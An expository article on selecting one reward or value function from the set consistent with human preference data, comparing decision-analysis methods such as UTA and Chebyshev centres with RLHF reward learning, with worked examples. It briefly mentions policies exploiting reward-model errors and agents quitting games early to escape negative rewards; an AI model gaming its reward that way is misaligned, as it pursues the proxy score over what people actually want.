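# Choosing one reward model from the set consistent with human preference data: central, robust and pessimistic rules

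## Two fields that infer values from examples

Most people can say which of two options they prefer, but few can write down a formula for what they value. Two research fields try to infer such a formula from people's judgements of examples. Preference disaggregation, a branch of decision analysis, infers a value function from a decision maker's overall judgements of a few example options. A value function gives each option a score, with higher scores for better options. Reward learning, a branch of machine learning, infers much the same kind of function from people's comparisons and then trains an AI system to score well on it.

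In both fields, a finite set of comparisons rarely narrows the possibilities to a single function. The functions that fit every comparison made so far form the compatible set, and they can differ on options that nobody has judged. A selection rule picks one function from this set, or one decision, when the data leave several possible. Decision analysts have proposed explicit rules since the early 1980s. In reward learning, the training procedure often determines the choice without anyone stating the rule.

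### Preference disaggregation and UTA

Decision analysts compare options that differ on several criteria, where no option is best on all of them. Traditionally, the analyst first builds a scoring function by asking the decision maker to weight the criteria, then ranks the options by their weighted sums. In *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) explain that people find weights hard to supply because each one is an exchange rate. To weight price and journey time, someone has to know how much money makes up for a lost minute, and has to accept that the rate stays the same along the whole scale. By 1967 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had listed twenty-four methods for estimating such functions, which Hüllermeier and Słowiński take as a sign of how hard it is to specify them directly. They also cite psychological work from the 1970s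 which found that decision makers are more confident making decisions than explaining them.

Disaggregation reverses the order, so the decision maker first judges whole options and the analyst then works back to a formula that would have produced those judgements. UTA (from the French *utilités additives*) established this approach. In *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos (1982) set out to combine several criteria into one, using only a person's subjective ranking of some options and how those options performed on each criterion.

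The decision maker first ranks a few reference options. These can be past decisions, a sample of the options now on the table, or invented profiles that are easy to judge. UTA then assumes that value is additive:

U(a) = u₁(g₁(a)) + u₂(g₂(a)) + … + uₙ(gₙ(a))

Here gᵢ(a) is the performance of option a on criterion i, and uᵢ is a curve that converts it into value. Each curve starts at zero for the worst performance and never falls as performance improves, and the curves' top values add up to one. In UTA, each curve consists of a few straight segments, so the only unknowns are its heights at the breakpoints. A linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) then finds heights that put the reference options in the decision maker's order, with a small minimum gap between consecutive ranks. If no heights can do that, the program returns the ones that need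 the smallest total correction to the scores.

Yannis Siskos, co-inventor of the method, works through an example in his lecture slides, *UTA Methods & Applications* (2018). A traveller ranks five ways of making a journey by price, time and comfort, meaning the chance of finding a seat. The RER, the Paris express railway, is first, followed by two metro routes tied for second, the bus and the taxi. Price has two segments, and time and comfort have three each, so the program has eight unknown steps to solve for. Its solution reproduces the ranking with zero error.

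### Reward learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the training of an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

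R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so someone has to write the reward function. Small mistakes in that function can have large effects. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the handwritten function with one learned from people. In its best-known early version, by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, people watched pairs of short clips of an agent playing Atari games and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to predict reward from those choices, and the agent trained on the predictions. Such a network is called a reward model, which is a learned value function used as the target for training a policy or selecting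 among outputs.

To turn choices into scores, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model. It treats each comparison as a noisy reading of an underlying score difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, people should prefer each half the time. If A scores one point higher, they should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the person's choice.

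With language models the set-up is simpler than in a game. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that he has kept updating through 2026, describes the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action, with one reward at the end and no discounting. He gives OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the canonical recipe. Its developers first fine-tuned a base model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. They then collected comparisons between responses to about 33,000 prompts and fitted a reward model. Finally they used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts to raise the reward model's score, normally with a brake:

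maximise: expected reward − β × (divergence of the policy from its starting point)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the model it started from. Developers add this constraint because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will exploit its errors. They can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning, by generating several responses and keeping the one that scores highest, either to show to the user or to use in further fine-tuning.

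Learned reward models are now used alongside other training signals. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which became popular in 2025 with reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, scores a response with a checker, such as one that tests whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but is still limited to the same finite data. In several 2026 recipes, including those for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers train specialist models and then distil them into one. Preference reward models are still used where no checker exists. The last stage of R1's training, for example, combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Lambert notes that developers of the leading closed models have not published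 full details, so outsiders do not know how much of that training still depends on learned preferences.

### One ranking, two models

Siskos's traveller example shows how loosely a perfect fit can constrain a model. The eight unknown steps must add up to one and respect the tie between the metro routes, which leaves six dimensions in which they can vary. Three strict preferences and the rule that no curve may fall limit how far they can vary. Siskos solves the program three more times, each time pushing the weight of one criterion as high as the ranking allows. One solution puts 94% of the total weight on price, and another puts 95% on journey time.

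The table gives the scores that follow from those two solutions. The tram and the express shuttle are additions to his example, and the traveller has not ranked them.

| Option | Price | Minutes | Chance of a seat | Traveller's rank | Price-heavy model | Time-heavy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RER | 3 | 10 | little | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Metro, route 1 | 4 | 20 | great | 2 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
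| Metro, route 2 | 2 | 20 | none | 2 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Bus | 6 | 40 | none | 3 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Taxi | 30 | 30 | great | 4 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Tram (new) | 2 | 40 | none | – | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Express shuttle (new) | 30 | 10 | none | – | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Both models put the five ranked options in exactly the traveller's order, tie included. On the two new options they could hardly disagree more.

The last two columns can also serve as reward models for a journey-planning agent. If the RER closes for the day, an agent trained on the time-heavy model takes the express, which costs fifteen times as much as the tram. An agent trained on the price-heavy model avoids the express almost as strongly as it avoids the taxi, and has no preference between the tram and the metro. The traveller's ranking does not determine which agent is doing what the traveller wants.

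A Bradley–Terry fit would rate these two models differently, because the likelihood depends on the size of the gaps as well as their direction, but it still could not determine the value of an assured seat. That is the top level of Siskos's comfort scale, and none of the five ranked options has it. A reward model could therefore give any bonus for an assured seat without changing the scores of the compared options or the likelihood. Siskos's third solution, which gives comfort as much weight as possible, puts 0.41 of all the available value on the step up to an assured seat.

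Hüllermeier and Słowiński call this ambiguity UTA's main weakness. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) write that in the methods they reviewed, the choice of one function from the compatible set "is either arbitrary or left to the DM" (the decision maker). They doubt that most decision makers can read the curves well enough to choose.

### A recommendation or a target

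How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the function is for. In decision aiding, the end product is a recommendation to a person who can respond to it. An analyst could show the traveller both columns. The traveller might reply that no ten-minute ride is worth 30, and this extra comparison between the express and the tram would eliminate the time-heavy model. Hüllermeier and Słowiński stress that decision aiding, in the tradition they follow, does not assume that the decision maker's preferences already existed. The person partly works them out by seeing what each candidate function implies. The judgements are few, but they come from one person or a small group, who can revise them.

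Preference learning in machine learning usually pools judgements from many people. It has far more data and far more noise, and it treats the function as something that already exists, to be estimated. In RLHF the result is normally a large neural network, with no price curve to inspect. Lambert adds in *The Nature of Preferences* that even at its best, this kind of modelling reduces many dimensions of preference to one number, and that people's preferences drift while they are labelling. Developers then train an agent to maximise the reward model's output. Kaufmann and colleagues identify this step as a source of trouble, because the reward model was fitted to compare trajectories, and a model that does this well may still produce a poor policy.

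In the transport example, either model adequately describes the traveller's ranking, but the time-heavy model is a strange target to pursue. It assigns 90% of all attainable value to cutting the journey from twenty minutes to ten, and an optimiser will buy that cut at any price up to 30, the top of the scale. The traveller never expressed such a preference, but the five ranked options don't rule it out. An optimiser is much more likely than a human reader to act on it, because an optimiser searches for high scores.

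Researchers have responded to the selection problem in three main ways. One is to choose a model from the middle of the compatible set, such as an average or a geometric centre. Another is to use only what all the compatible models agree on. Greco and colleagues, for example, rank one option at least as high as another only if every compatible function does. The third is to choose the decision that holds up best if the least favourable compatible reward model is the true one.

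## From comparisons to a set of admissible models

The two transport models that differed on the tram and the express satisfy the same constraints. Each constraint divides the space of possible models along a flat boundary and excludes those on one side. The models that satisfy every constraint form the compatible set.

### Constraints on an additive value function

The rises across the segments of a UTA curve determine the whole curve. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, use this to write an option's score as a product of two lists:

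U(a) = v · A(a)

The list v contains the unknown rises, or steps, across the segments of all the criteria. The list A(a) contains the fraction of each segment that option a covers. This fraction is 1 if a is past the segment, 0 if a hasn't reached it, and between 0 and 1 if a falls within it. The score of a is the sum of the products of matching entries in v and A(a).

In the transport example, the price scale runs from 30 (worst) to 2 (best), with a breakpoint at 16. The bus costs 6, so it covers all of the first price segment and 10/14, or 0.71, of the second. It has the worst time and the worst comfort, so its list is (1, 0.71, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The second metro route costs 2, takes 20 minutes and offers no seat, so its list is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The analyst can fill in these lists before the traveller expresses any preference.

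In terms of these steps, UTA's constraints are:

- Monotonicity: every step is at least 0.
- Normalisation: the steps add up to 1.
- Preference: if the traveller prefers a to b, then v · (A(a) − A(b)) ≥ δ, where δ is the minimum gap.
- Indifference: if the traveller ranks a and b equal, then v · (A(a) − A(b)) = 0.

Ranking the second metro route above the bus therefore adds the inequality 0.29v₂ + v₃ + v₄ ≥ 0.05, where 0.05 is the gap Siskos uses. This means the last few units saved on the fare, plus the time saved, must be worth at least 0.05. The method needs a gap because linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities, but the modeller chooses its size. On a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.05 allows at most 21 separate ranks and excludes any model that reproduces the ranking by a narrower margin.

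Each inequality restricts the models to one side of a flat surface, and each tie restricts them to the surface itself. Together, these finitely many constraints define a polyhedron. It is bounded because steps that are non-negative and add up to 1 cannot individually exceed 1. It is convex because if two models satisfy a linear inequality, so does any weighted average of them. So if two different models fit the ranking, infinitely many do. Any linear quantity, such as the total weight on price or the score gap between two options, reaches its highest and lowest values at corners of the polyhedron, where a linear program can find them. Siskos's price-heavy and time-heavy solutions came from searches of this kind.

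The polyhedron depends on the chosen family of models as well as on the answers. If the analyst splits a price segment in two, the family keeps every old curve and gains new ones, so the set can only grow. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) makes the general point for a broad class of additive models that if one family fits the comparisons, any family that extends it fits them too. Removing a criterion can only shrink the set, since it amounts to setting all of that criterion's steps to zero.

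### The same construction for a linear reward

The simplest reward functions in reward learning are weighted sums of features. If φ lists the measurable features of a state and action, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, the reward is w · φ. Summing over a trajectory τ gives its return:

R(τ) = w · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) = φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the weights w must satisfy w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0. This inequality has the same form as the UTA constraint, but with feature totals instead of segment fractions and weights instead of steps.

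The compatible set is unbounded, because if w satisfies the inequalities, so does 10w. The weights w = 0 also satisfy every inequality, by rating everything equally. One remedy is to follow UTA in requiring non-negative weights that add up to 1. Fixing the total mostly just sets the scale, but requiring non-negative weights makes the substantive assumption that more of each feature is never bad.

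The final layer of a large neural reward model is usually a linear function of features that the network has learned. If training adjusted only that layer, the compatible set would again be a polyhedron, though possibly an unbounded one. Training normally adjusts the features too, so the set does not have such a simple shape.

### A triangle of weights

Suppose a reward model scores an assistant's answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, each from 0 to 1, and combines the scores with non-negative weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. Before any comparisons are collected, the possible weights form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

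A person now prefers an answer rated (1, 0, 0.5) to one rated (0, 1, 0.5). The ratings differ by (1, −1, 0), so w₁ ≥ w₂, which rules out half of the triangle. The same person prefers (0.5, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0, 1), so w₂ ≥ w₃, which rules out two-thirds of what was left. The remaining region is a triangle with one-sixth of the original area and corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

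The assistant then has to choose between two new answers. P = (1, 0, 0) is perfectly accurate, impossible to follow and far too long. Q = (0.55, 0.55, 0.55) is middling in every respect. P has reward w₁, and Q has reward 0.55 whatever the weights are, because the weights add up to 1.

| Corner of the compatible set | Worth of P | Worth of Q | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.55 | P |
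| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.55 | Q |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.33 | 0.55 | Q |

P is better when w₁ exceeds 0.55, and the two comparisons allow any value of w₁ from one-third to 1.

More comparisons help only if they cut the triangle. If the person then prefers (1, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5, 1), the new inequality is w₁ ≥ w₃, which already follows from the other two. Any number of such answers would leave the triangle unchanged. One question comparing P and Q would cut it along the line w₁ = 0.55 and settle the choice.

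### What more comparisons cannot settle

Some ambiguity about the reward function remains however much data we collect, because some changes to the function would leave every possible observation the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which changes these are for several kinds of feedback.

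The simplest case is adding a constant c to the reward at every step. If two clips have the same length and there is no discounting, this raises both totals equally, so the difference between them stays the same. The constant is harmless when every episode has the same length, but Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that it can change the best policy when an agent can finish early. Suppose each step in a grid earns −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The best policy is to go straight there. If we add 2 to every step, each step earns 1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish these two rewards. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their own episodic grid worlds, where the standard method performed disastrously until they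 added a workaround.

With language models, people usually compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt does not change how well a reward model fits the data. These constants do not affect which response to a prompt scores best, but they make it risky to compare raw scores across prompts.

Potential shaping generalizes this. It assigns every state s a number h(s) and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent receives a bonus on arriving in each state and loses it on leaving, so over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel and only −h(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The total discounted reward of every trajectory from the same start therefore shifts by the same amount. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

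Whether comparisons can reveal the scale of the rewards depends on how people answer. If they always pick the option with the higher return, doubling every reward leaves their answers unchanged. If they answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, doubling the rewards makes their answers more consistent, which enough data would reveal. Even then, the data determine the scale only relative to the noise, because doubling the rewards while halving the model's sharpness parameter gives identical probabilities. Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner knows this parameter in advance.

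Finally, comparisons cannot reveal the reward for a transition that no trajectory can contain. The table summarises their results for unlimited data.

| Kind of comparison | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy (Bradley–Terry) choices between clips | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories | Rewards for unreachable transitions; potential shaping with the same h at every starting state |
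| Noiseless choices between clips | Scale and rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, any order-preserving change to the rewards that keeps zero at zero |
| Noiseless choices between whole trajectories | At least scale, the same potential shaping and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Exactly scale, the same potential shaping and rewards for unreachable transitions |

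Noisy choices between clips narrow the set of admissible reward models so much partly because Skalse and colleagues allow clips of different lengths, including an empty one. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the comparisons between clips of different lengths.

### Rankings and risky choices

Noisy answers carry more information than perfect ones. Knox and colleagues show why with a small counterexample. An agent can take a safe action, which earns 0, or a risky one, which has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11, because it then earns 0.5 on average, but worse if the win is worth 9, because it then loses 0.5 on average.

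Suppose people compare what actually happened and never make mistakes. They prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. Even infinitely many of their answers would fit both rewards perfectly, though the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

A ranking of sure outcomes gives only the order of their scores, which is ordinal information. Expected value also depends on the gaps between the scores, which are cardinal information. Widening the gap between the win and the safe outcome doesn't change the ranking, but it changes the expected value of a gamble between the win and the loss. An additive value function recovers some information about gaps, because the gains and losses in the person's trade-offs between criteria have to balance, but it doesn't reveal their attitude to risk. Someone whose value function puts three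 options at 0, 0.5 and 1 may prefer the middle one to a coin toss between the other two.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate at which people contradict the ranking indicates how large the reward gaps are. In the example from Knox and colleagues, about one answer in 8,000 would favour the safe outcome over a win worth 9, and about one in 60,000 would favour it over a win worth 11. A learner could therefore distinguish the two rewards in principle, but it would need very many answers to the same question and a noise model that remains accurate at such low probabilities. Skalse and colleagues stress that this cardinal information depends on the particular form of the noise, and that many other kinds of error would not provide it.

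Asking about gambles directly is more reliable. If the person prefers the risky action to the safe one, the win must be worth at least 10. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, listed under 2013, shows that a preference between two lotteries is also a linear constraint on the unknown weights, because an expected score is a weighted sum. Each answer to a lottery question therefore adds one more linear constraint to the polyhedron.

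Knox and colleagues suggest instead that people may judge how good the decisions in a clip were, and not only the rewards collected during it. Their model uses regret, the amount by which the actions in a clip fall short of optimal ones. If the win is worth 11, a person judging by regret prefers even a losing gamble to the safe action, because gambling was the right decision. If it is worth 9, the preference reverses. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify the optimal policies, with or without noise. They also collected preferences from online workers in a simulated delivery task, where the regret model predicted people's choices better and led to better policies. The inequality that each answer adds to the compatible set therefore depends on an assumption about what people were comparing.

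### When the leftover ambiguity does no harm

A learner doesn't always need to know the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues give a simple test. Let f(R) be the data that reward R would produce and g(R) the result someone wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. In words, any two rewards that the data cannot separate must lead to the same result. For finding an optimal policy in a fixed environment, noisy trajectory comparisons pass the test. Noiseless ones can fail it, as the gamble shows.

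The scale of the reward doesn't affect a system that generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. But it matters a lot in the usual RLHF objective, where doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting point.

Ambiguity that was harmless in training can become a problem in a new environment, because states that were out of reach may become reachable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the reachable states differ a lot between the two environments, the learned reward in the new one will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some functions over others that fit equally well. This bias then acts as an unstated selection rule. They also caution that ambiguity can matter when training is imperfect, because two rewards can share an optimal policy but rank the other policies differently, and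 reinforcement learning often produces a policy that is not optimal.

These theorems assume unlimited data. With a finite dataset, the same test applies to the whole compatible set, which is larger. In the triangle example, if Q were rated only 0.3 on each feature, P would be the better answer throughout the triangle, because w₁ is never below one-third, and there would be no need to narrow the weights further. With Q at 0.55, the better answer depends on which weights in the triangle are used.

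### When the answers contradict each other

Suppose the person who preferred accuracy to clarity, and clarity to brevity, later prefers the brief answer (0, 0.5, 1) to the accurate answer (1, 0.5, 0). This adds the inequality w₃ ≥ w₁. Only the equal weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) satisfy all three inequalities, and they give both answers in each pair the same score, so they reproduce none of the person's preferences. If the preferred answer must score at least 0.1 higher in each pair, the three inequalities add up to 0 ≥ 0.3, which is impossible, so the polyhedron is empty.

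The polyhedron can be empty because the family of models is too narrow, even if the person made no mistake. Someone who likes balance might prefer (0.5, 0.5, 0) to both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). No linear reward can represent this preference, because the average of w₁ and w₂ cannot exceed both. An additive model with curves that rise steeply and then flatten can represent it. *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) works through a case in which two comparisons are incompatible only when combined with linear curves and non-negative weights. The decision maker resolves the conflict by removing one option from the ranking, though a richer family of models might have made that unnecessary.

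If the family is sound and the answers conflict, one repair is to allow errors in the scores. The original UTA gives each reference option a single error term, which can only raise its score. Siskos explains that this is clumsy when an option scores too high. Suppose four options score 0.5 and a fifth, which should rank below them, scores 0.7. UTA has to raise all four, although lowering the fifth would take only a quarter of the total error. UTASTAR, which Siskos and Yannacopoulos introduced in 1985, gives every option two error terms, one for overestimation and one for underestimation, and minimises their total. In their tests, it needed fewer computing steps than UTA, left less total error and reproduced the original rankings more closely.

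If the minimum total error is zero, a compatible model exists. If it is positive, the analyst can admit every model whose total error is close to the minimum. Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei (2026), in *Best-Worst Disaggregation*, note that these near-best models again form a bounded polyhedron, so the analyst still has to choose among them. In the triangle example, with one error term per comparison, the minimum is 0.3, and every model in a small triangle around equal weights achieves it.

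Another repair is to withdraw answers. *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues, 2002) attaches an on–off switch to each earlier constraint and searches for the fewest that must be switched off to accommodate a new one. It then excludes that solution and searches again, which produces a list of alternatives. In one example, an eighth constraint contradicts the previous seven, and the decision maker can withdraw the eighth, the first and second, the second and third, or the third to sixth together. The list includes larger sets because people may rather give up two statements they care little about than one they care about a lot. The decision maker chooses among the sets, and Mousseau and colleagues see this as a chance for people to learn about their own preferences. *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple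 criteria sorting models* (Mousseau, Dias and Figueira, 2006) extends the approach so that a judgement can be relaxed instead of deleted, and takes into account how confident the person was in it.

Counting withdrawals doesn't help in the triangle example, because withdrawing any one of the three answers restores consistency. An analyst who cannot ask the person could keep all three possibilities. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) does something similar for choices between lotteries, by allowing up to a fixed share of the answers to be wrong without specifying which. The admissible set may then no longer be convex. In the triangle example, it consists of three separate pieces, and equal weights, which lie in the middle of them, satisfy none of the three answers. Averaging the models in such a set can therefore produce a model outside it.

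Statisticians would more naturally treat every answer as noisy from the start. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each set of weights assigns a probability to the answers, and the logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood ℓ(w). If ŵ is the best-fitting set of weights, a confidence region contains all the weights that fit almost as well:

ℓ(w) ≥ ℓ(ŵ) − c

With two free weights, as in the triangle, standard large-sample theory gives c ≈ 3 for 95% confidence. For a linear reward, the region is convex with curved sides. Pessimistic methods often start from a region like this and choose the decision that does best in the worst case over the reward models in it.

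The likelihood also needs a sharpness factor, which multiplies score differences before they enter the Bradley–Terry formula. Scores in the example differ by at most 1, so without this factor even the largest difference would produce only 73% agreement. The table uses a factor of 5 and shows how each repair affects the choice between P and Q. The last row is only an illustration, because three answers are far too few for the 95% figure to be accurate.

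| Repair | Range of w₁ | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total error | 0.23 to 0.43 | Q |
| Withdraw "accuracy over clarity" | 0 to 0.23 | Q |
| Withdraw "clarity over brevity" | 0.10 to 0.45 | Q |
| Withdraw "brevity over accuracy" | 0.43 to 0.90 | Undecided |
| 95% likelihood region | 0 to 0.91 | Undecided |

Minimising error makes Q look like a safe choice only because it moves the weights closer to equal. Three conflicting answers provide little information, and the likelihood region reflects this.

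Hard constraints are rarely workable for large datasets. With the same sharpness factor and a true score gap of 0.5, a person would choose the option with the lower true score about 8% of the time. If the question were asked 100 times, the chance that every answer would agree with the true scores is less than 1 in 2,000, and one contrary answer is enough to exclude the true model. A likelihood instead gives less weight to models that make an observed answer improbable, so later answers can outweigh a contrary one.

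This tolerance depends on the noise model being right. If the logistic curve misdescribes how people err, collecting more answers can shrink the confidence region around the wrong weights. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the corresponding problem for rewards learned from demonstrations, and argue that no simple model of human behaviour will be free of error. Contradictory answers may also come from two people who want different things rather than from one person's mistake.

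## Rules that pick a model in the middle of the set

When the answers are consistent, an analyst who needs a single model could pick any point in the compatible set, but decision analysts usually look for one near the middle. A model close to an edge barely satisfies one of the constraints, and a model at a corner, such as the price-heavy one in the transport example, pushes some weight as far as the ranking allows. Beuthe and Scannella (1996), in *Applications comparées des méthodes d'analyse multicritère UTA*, say the analyst could instead ask the decision maker more questions, but warn that this can become laborious.

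There are several ways to define the middle of the set. *Selection of a representative value function in robust multiple criteria ranking* compares the main ones used with UTA. These definitions lead to different choices between the answers P and Q even on the small triangle of weights for accuracy, clarity and brevity.

### Slack as a budget

The triangle has three edges, and every model in it has a slack for each one:

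d₁ = w₁ − w₂ (accuracy counts at least as much as clarity)
d₂ = w₂ − w₃ (clarity counts at least as much as brevity)
d₃ = w₃ (more brevity is never bad)

The slacks d₁ and d₂ are the score gaps in the person's two comparisons. The slack d₃ belongs to a monotonicity constraint and is simply the weight on brevity. Because the weights add up to 1,

d₁ + 2d₂ + 3d₃ = 1

Choosing a model therefore means dividing a fixed budget among the three slacks. Each unit of slack on brevity uses the most of this budget, because raising w₃ without narrowing the other two gaps requires raising w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. The slacks determine the weights, with w₁ = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ and w₂ = d₂ + d₃.

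As before, the accurate but unreadable answer P is worth w₁ and the middling answer Q is worth 0.55, so an assistant gives P if w₁ is above 0.55 in the chosen model and Q if it is below.

### Making the smallest gap as large as possible

UTA fixes the minimum gap δ between ranks in advance. Beuthe and Scannella took up a suggestion by Srinivasan and Shocker and made δ the quantity to maximise. Once the ordinary program has reproduced the ranking without error, their UTAMP1 solves another one:

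maximise δ
subject to U(a) − U(b) ≥ δ whenever the person prefers a to b,
with ties, monotonicity and normalisation as before

One rule picks the model that separates the compared options most clearly. In *Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting*, Wójcik, Kadziński and Ciomek (2022) review an existing version of this rule for sorting options into ordered classes. They write that it keeps the model away from the boundaries of the set of models compatible with the preference data.

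In the triangle, UTAMP1 maximises the smaller of d₁ and d₂ and gives no credit for d₃, so the whole budget goes to the two comparisons. Each gap is 1/3, and the weights are (2/3, 1/3, 0). This model lies on an edge of the triangle and ignores brevity. The person said only that clarity matters more than brevity, but a policy trained on this model would have no reason to keep its answers short. P is worth 0.667, so the assistant gives P.

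The result also depends on how far apart the compared options were. Suppose the person had chosen (0.5, 0.75, 0.25) over (0.5, 0.25, 0.75) in the second comparison. That choice rules out the same weights, but the score gap is half as large, so UTAMP1 moves to (0.6, 0.4, 0). When Beuthe and Scannella tried to recover a known function with curved components, the models that maximised δ never gave any criterion its true weight.

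Their second rule, UTAMP2, also rewards slack on monotonicity. It adds a variable s, the smallest rise on any segment of any curve:

maximise δ + s
subject to the same constraints, with every step at least s

Wójcik and colleagues explain that the extra term discourages flat stretches and helps prevent criteria from dropping out. It also limits how sharply a curve can bend. Beuthe and Scannella argue that an analyst can simply add δ and s because both are amounts of value, though they also allow weighting one more heavily.

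In the triangle, brevity has the smallest weight, so s equals d₃. With both gaps at δ, the requirement that the weights sum to 1 becomes 3δ + 3s = 1, so δ + s is always 1/3. Every model on the line from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is therefore optimal. Some of these models score P higher and others score Q higher, so the choice between P and Q depends on which model the software returns. Weighting δ slightly more than s gives the UTAMP1 solution. Weighting s slightly more gives equal weights, which score the two options in each comparison the same, as if the person had expressed no preference. The tie is partly due to the simplicity of the example, since UTAMP2 had a unique solution in both of Beuthe and Scannella's tests.

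An analyst can avoid the tie by requiring the same margin m on all three edges and maximizing m. Then 6m = 1, and the weights are (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), so every feature has a positive weight. P is worth only 0.5, so the assistant gives Q.

### The largest ball, and the other Chebyshev centre

A common margin treats a unit of slack the same on every edge, but slack is not distance. For each unit of distance from the edge where accuracy and clarity have equal weight, d₁ grows by √2, or about 1.41. For each unit of distance from the edge where brevity has no weight, d₃ grows by √(2/3), or about 0.82. The largest-ball centre corrects for this:

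maximise r
subject to slackᵢ ≥ r × ‖aᵢ‖ for every inequality i

Here ‖aᵢ‖ is the rate at which slack i grows with distance from its edge. The weights can move by up to the radius r from the centre, in any direction within the plane of the triangle, and still agree with every comparison. The centre is at about (0.545, 0.333, 0.122), with a radius of about 0.15. At these weights, P is worth 0.545, which is 0.005 less than Q.

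Wójcik and colleagues call this kind of solution central because it is equally distant from all the essential constraints. That is true in the triangle, where the largest circle touches all three edges, but not always in a long, narrow set, where the largest ball may touch only the long sides. The ball can then slide along them, so the centre is not unique, and the constraints at the far ends have little or no influence.

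The analyst also has to decide whether to measure distance in a way that accounts for the weights having to add up to 1. Wójcik and colleagues' formula doesn't account for this, because it uses the raw coefficients of each constraint. For the three weights here, it gives (0.529, 0.333, 0.138).

Decision analysts call the largest-ball centre the Chebyshev centre. Confusingly, the same name also refers to the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the set:

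minimise over c: the greatest distance from c to any compatible model

This rule limits the worst possible error in the weights. The triangle has a right angle at (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the smallest enclosing circle is centred halfway along the longest side, at (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). No compatible model is more than about 0.41 away from this centre. But the centre lies on an edge, where clarity and brevity have equal weight, so it does not reproduce the person's preference for clarity. It also favours P, whereas the largest-ball centre favours Q. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the name in this enclosing sense in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, for a reward that may lie outside the compatible set.

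### Multiplying the slacks

In *ACUTA* (2010), Bous, Fortemps and colleagues object that existing methods sometimes settle the choice arbitrarily, and propose the analytic centre instead:

maximise log d₁ + log d₂ + … + log dₖ

Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the slacks is the same as maximising their product. As any slack approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the solution never lies on the boundary of the set and no feature drops out. The objective is also strictly concave, so the midpoint between two different models always has a higher value than the average of their two values. There is therefore only one best model, and Newton's method finds it.

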